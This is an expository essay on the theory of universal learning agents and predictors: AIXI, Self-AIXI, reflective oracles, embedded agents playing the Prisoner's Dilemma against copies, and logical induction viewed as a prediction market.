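AIXI, proposed by Marcus Hutter, is a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and chooses the first action of the best plan. Finding that plan requires considering every possible sequence of future actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, looking 20 steps ahead involves 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences.

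In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined a variant called Self-AIXI that does not plan. It learns to predict its own actions in the same way that it learns to predict its environment. To evaluate an action, it asks how much reward would follow if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as it expects itself to behave. After a history h, it chooses

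π<sub>S</sub>(h) = the action a with the highest V(h, a), where

V(h, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from now on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In the expectation, a is the first action, a mixture of environments ξ (xi) generates the observations and rewards, and a mixture of policies ζ generates all later actions. AIXI's formula is the same except that each later action is the best one available instead of a prediction from ζ.

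Suppose an agent can go right and receive 3 points, or go left and then choose between 10 points and nothing. AIXI goes left because it plans to take the 10. If Self-AIXI assigns a 50% chance to taking the 10, it values going left at 5 and goes left too. Once there, it compares 10 with nothing and takes the 10. After observing its own choice, it will value going left more highly next time.

Catt and colleagues proved, under two assumptions, that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. In a small experiment, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

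The first assumption is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ. We cannot simply add it, because adding a policy to the mixture changes ζ, which changes the values V(h, a) and the policy that maximises them. The agent may then no longer follow the policy we added. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable class to later work.

Theorems 30 and 31 in Wyeth and colleagues' paper fill this gap. Both use the class of policies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle. Since the oracle can compare the values of two actions, the Self-AIXI policy belongs to this class even though it depends on a mixture of the whole class. In Theorem 30, only the policies use the oracle, and an ordinary algorithm must be able to estimate the predictions of the environment mixture, which rules out a mixture of all computable environments. In Theorem 31, the environments may use the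 oracle too, so the agent can consider all computable environments as well as environments that contain other agents like itself.

Catt and colleagues' second assumption, which remains unproved, is that the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent's policy achieves does not get much larger when the agent takes an action it would not normally take. The expected gap after the worst such departure must be less than 1/γ times the expected gap on the agent's usual path. If γ is 0.9, that allows an increase of up to about 11%. They call a policy with this property "sensible off-policy" and conjecture that Self-AIXI has it except in some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues describe the condition as slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

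The agent that can go left or right shows why such a condition might be needed. Suppose it starts by thinking there is only a 20% chance that it would take the 10 points if it went left. It then values going left at 2 and goes right for 3. Its prediction is wrong, since it would certainly take the 10 after going left. But if it always goes right, it may never see the evidence that would correct the prediction.

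An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually go left. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that Self-AIXI with such exploration comes within a small margin of the best possible performance, without needing the second assumption. The margin depends on how often the agent explores, since random actions lose some reward. This result applies to a modified agent, so it does not settle whether the original condition holds.

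Kim and Lee also define an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts only the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except for occasional random choices. This agent still needs a grain of truth, because its future rewards depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions. A correct predictor of its rewards must therefore already take the agent's own policy into account. A reflective oracle again provides a suitable class.

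### When one's own choice is evidence about others

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) combines them. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its environment and any other agents. An agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about what other agents will do.

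This matters when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Let q be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. The payoffs are the ones used for FairBot, with 2 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperating then earns 2q on average and defecting earns q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above 3/4. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own would always defect, because defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does.

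Treating one's own action as evidence in this way is called evidential decision theory. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational, and the mathematics does not settle the question. The paper proves that if such agents have a grain of truth, they converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

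The paper also uses reflective oracles to construct agents that consider all computable universes and have a grain of truth. These agents give simpler universes a higher prior probability. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can use the same program twice. The agents therefore expect some similarity between themselves and their environment from the start. How much similarity they expect, and whether it is enough to make them cooperate with a particular opponent, depends on the case.

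### Learning rules that use the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum asks what a reflective oracle adds to prediction when there are no actions or rewards. Kusum starts with Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by averaging the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. In the reflective version, the programs may use the oracle, so they can also use the predictor's averaged forecasts.

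This helps with rules that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the other bits so that it never becomes reliably confident about the repeated ones.

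The reflective predictor always learns such a rule. To prove this, Kusum constructs a rival that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. A program with the oracle can do this, so the rival is among the hypotheses that the predictor averages. The predictor can therefore do worse than the rival by only a limited total amount, however long the sequence is. Their forecasts differ only where the rule applies, so they must converge there.

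The theorem also covers rules that give a range of probabilities, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.7". It limits how many times, on average, the forecast falls far outside the range, and this limit depends on the length of the rule's description. If that length is 100 bits, including a constant that depends on the predictor, the forecast will be more than 0.1 outside the range fewer than 3,500 times on average.

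Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including one that an opponent chooses. For example, if it gives forecasts near 70% infinitely often, then about 70% of the bits that follow those forecasts are 1 in the long run. The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the edge of the chosen range, so that a tiny change in a forecast never has a large effect.

Suppose each bit is chosen to contradict a calibrated predictor, so that it is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If the forecasts were below 0.4 infinitely often, the bits they were for would all be 1, and the predictor would not be calibrated. The same argument rules out forecasts that are infinitely often more than some fixed distance from 1/2, on either side. The forecasts must therefore converge to 1/2, the value that a reflective oracle has to give the contrary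 program.

Kusum constructs a reflective predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in its class without consulting the oracle. The predictor stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after certain rare histories. For instance, it encodes a probability of 0.6 as a forecast of 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.53. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so this encoding hardly affects the predictor's performance.

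### Logical induction

No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle, so none of these learners could run on a computer exactly as defined. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes a predictor that is computable but far too slow for practical use. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises those probabilities at each time step.

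The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of 80%. A separate process lists more and more theorems, showing which shares have paid off. The traders are efficient programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

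The algorithm must find each day's prices while the traders react to them. As in the pollster's problem, this is possible if the traders react continuously to the price. Suppose there is one sentence and one trader, who buys below 80 cents, sells above it, and trades less and less as the price approaches it. At 80 cents the trader does nothing and so cannot profit. If a trader wants to buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where a share can never gain value. For many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and a search can find a close approximation. To handle many traders, the algorithm combines a growing list of them, with limited budgets, into a single trader.

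A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". There is one such sentence for each day. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 40 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 90 cents. A trader could repeat this forever, limiting its risk by waiting for earlier bets to pay off before making new ones. To prevent this, the prices of these sentences must converge to 80 cents.

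Each of these sentences is still true or false, because the price on day n is a definite number, which may be very slightly below or above 80 cents. But no efficient trader can predict which well enough to profit. A reflective oracle handles the contrary program by tossing a coin, whereas a logical inductor uses no randomness and relies on the traders' limited ability to calculate.

A logical inductor also learns what its own prices are, though not with perfect precision. If today's price for some sentence is clearly between 40 and 60 cents, the inductor will give a probability near 1 to the claim that the price is in that range. It cannot be equally sure about the claim that the self-referring sentence's price is below 80 cents, because that claim is the sentence itself.

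It has two further guarantees about its future beliefs. First, its current price for a sentence is close to the price it expects to give that sentence later. If it expected the price to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. Second, its current probabilities take its later ones into account. For example, on the assumption that it will one day give a sentence a probability above 70%, it already gives that sentence a probability of about 70% or more.

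The second guarantee would fail if it used a sharp threshold. An example is the sentence "next year, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If we know that next year's price will be above 50 cents, however slightly, then the sentence is false and we should give it probability 0, not the 50% or more that the guarantee would require. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold, which gives little weight to prices only just above 50 cents. The price of this sentence will be so close to 50 cents that the exception has little effect.

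These guarantees hold only in the limit. A trader that makes a large profit and then stops has not exploited the market, because its gains are finite. A logical inductor would still be one if the first billion days of its prices were replaced with nonsense. The calibration guarantees are also weaker than those for the reflective predictor. Kusum points out that a logical inductor's average error in general only has to keep returning close to zero, though it converges to zero if feedback about earlier sentences arrives in time. Kusum's predictor sees every bit before it has to forecast the next one.

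We can use the contrary program to prove that no algorithm can compute how long to wait for a price to settle near its limit. Consider sentences of the form "program p outputs 1". If p halts, the sentence can be proved or disproved, so its price converges to $1 or $0. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every such sentence, a day after which the price stays within 25 cents of its limit. We could then build an adjudicator that waits until that day has passed and returns "pass" if the price is above 50 cents and "fail" otherwise. It would always return a verdict, and it would be right about every program that halts. But the contrary program built from this adjudicator halts after either verdict and makes that verdict wrong, so no such algorithm exists.
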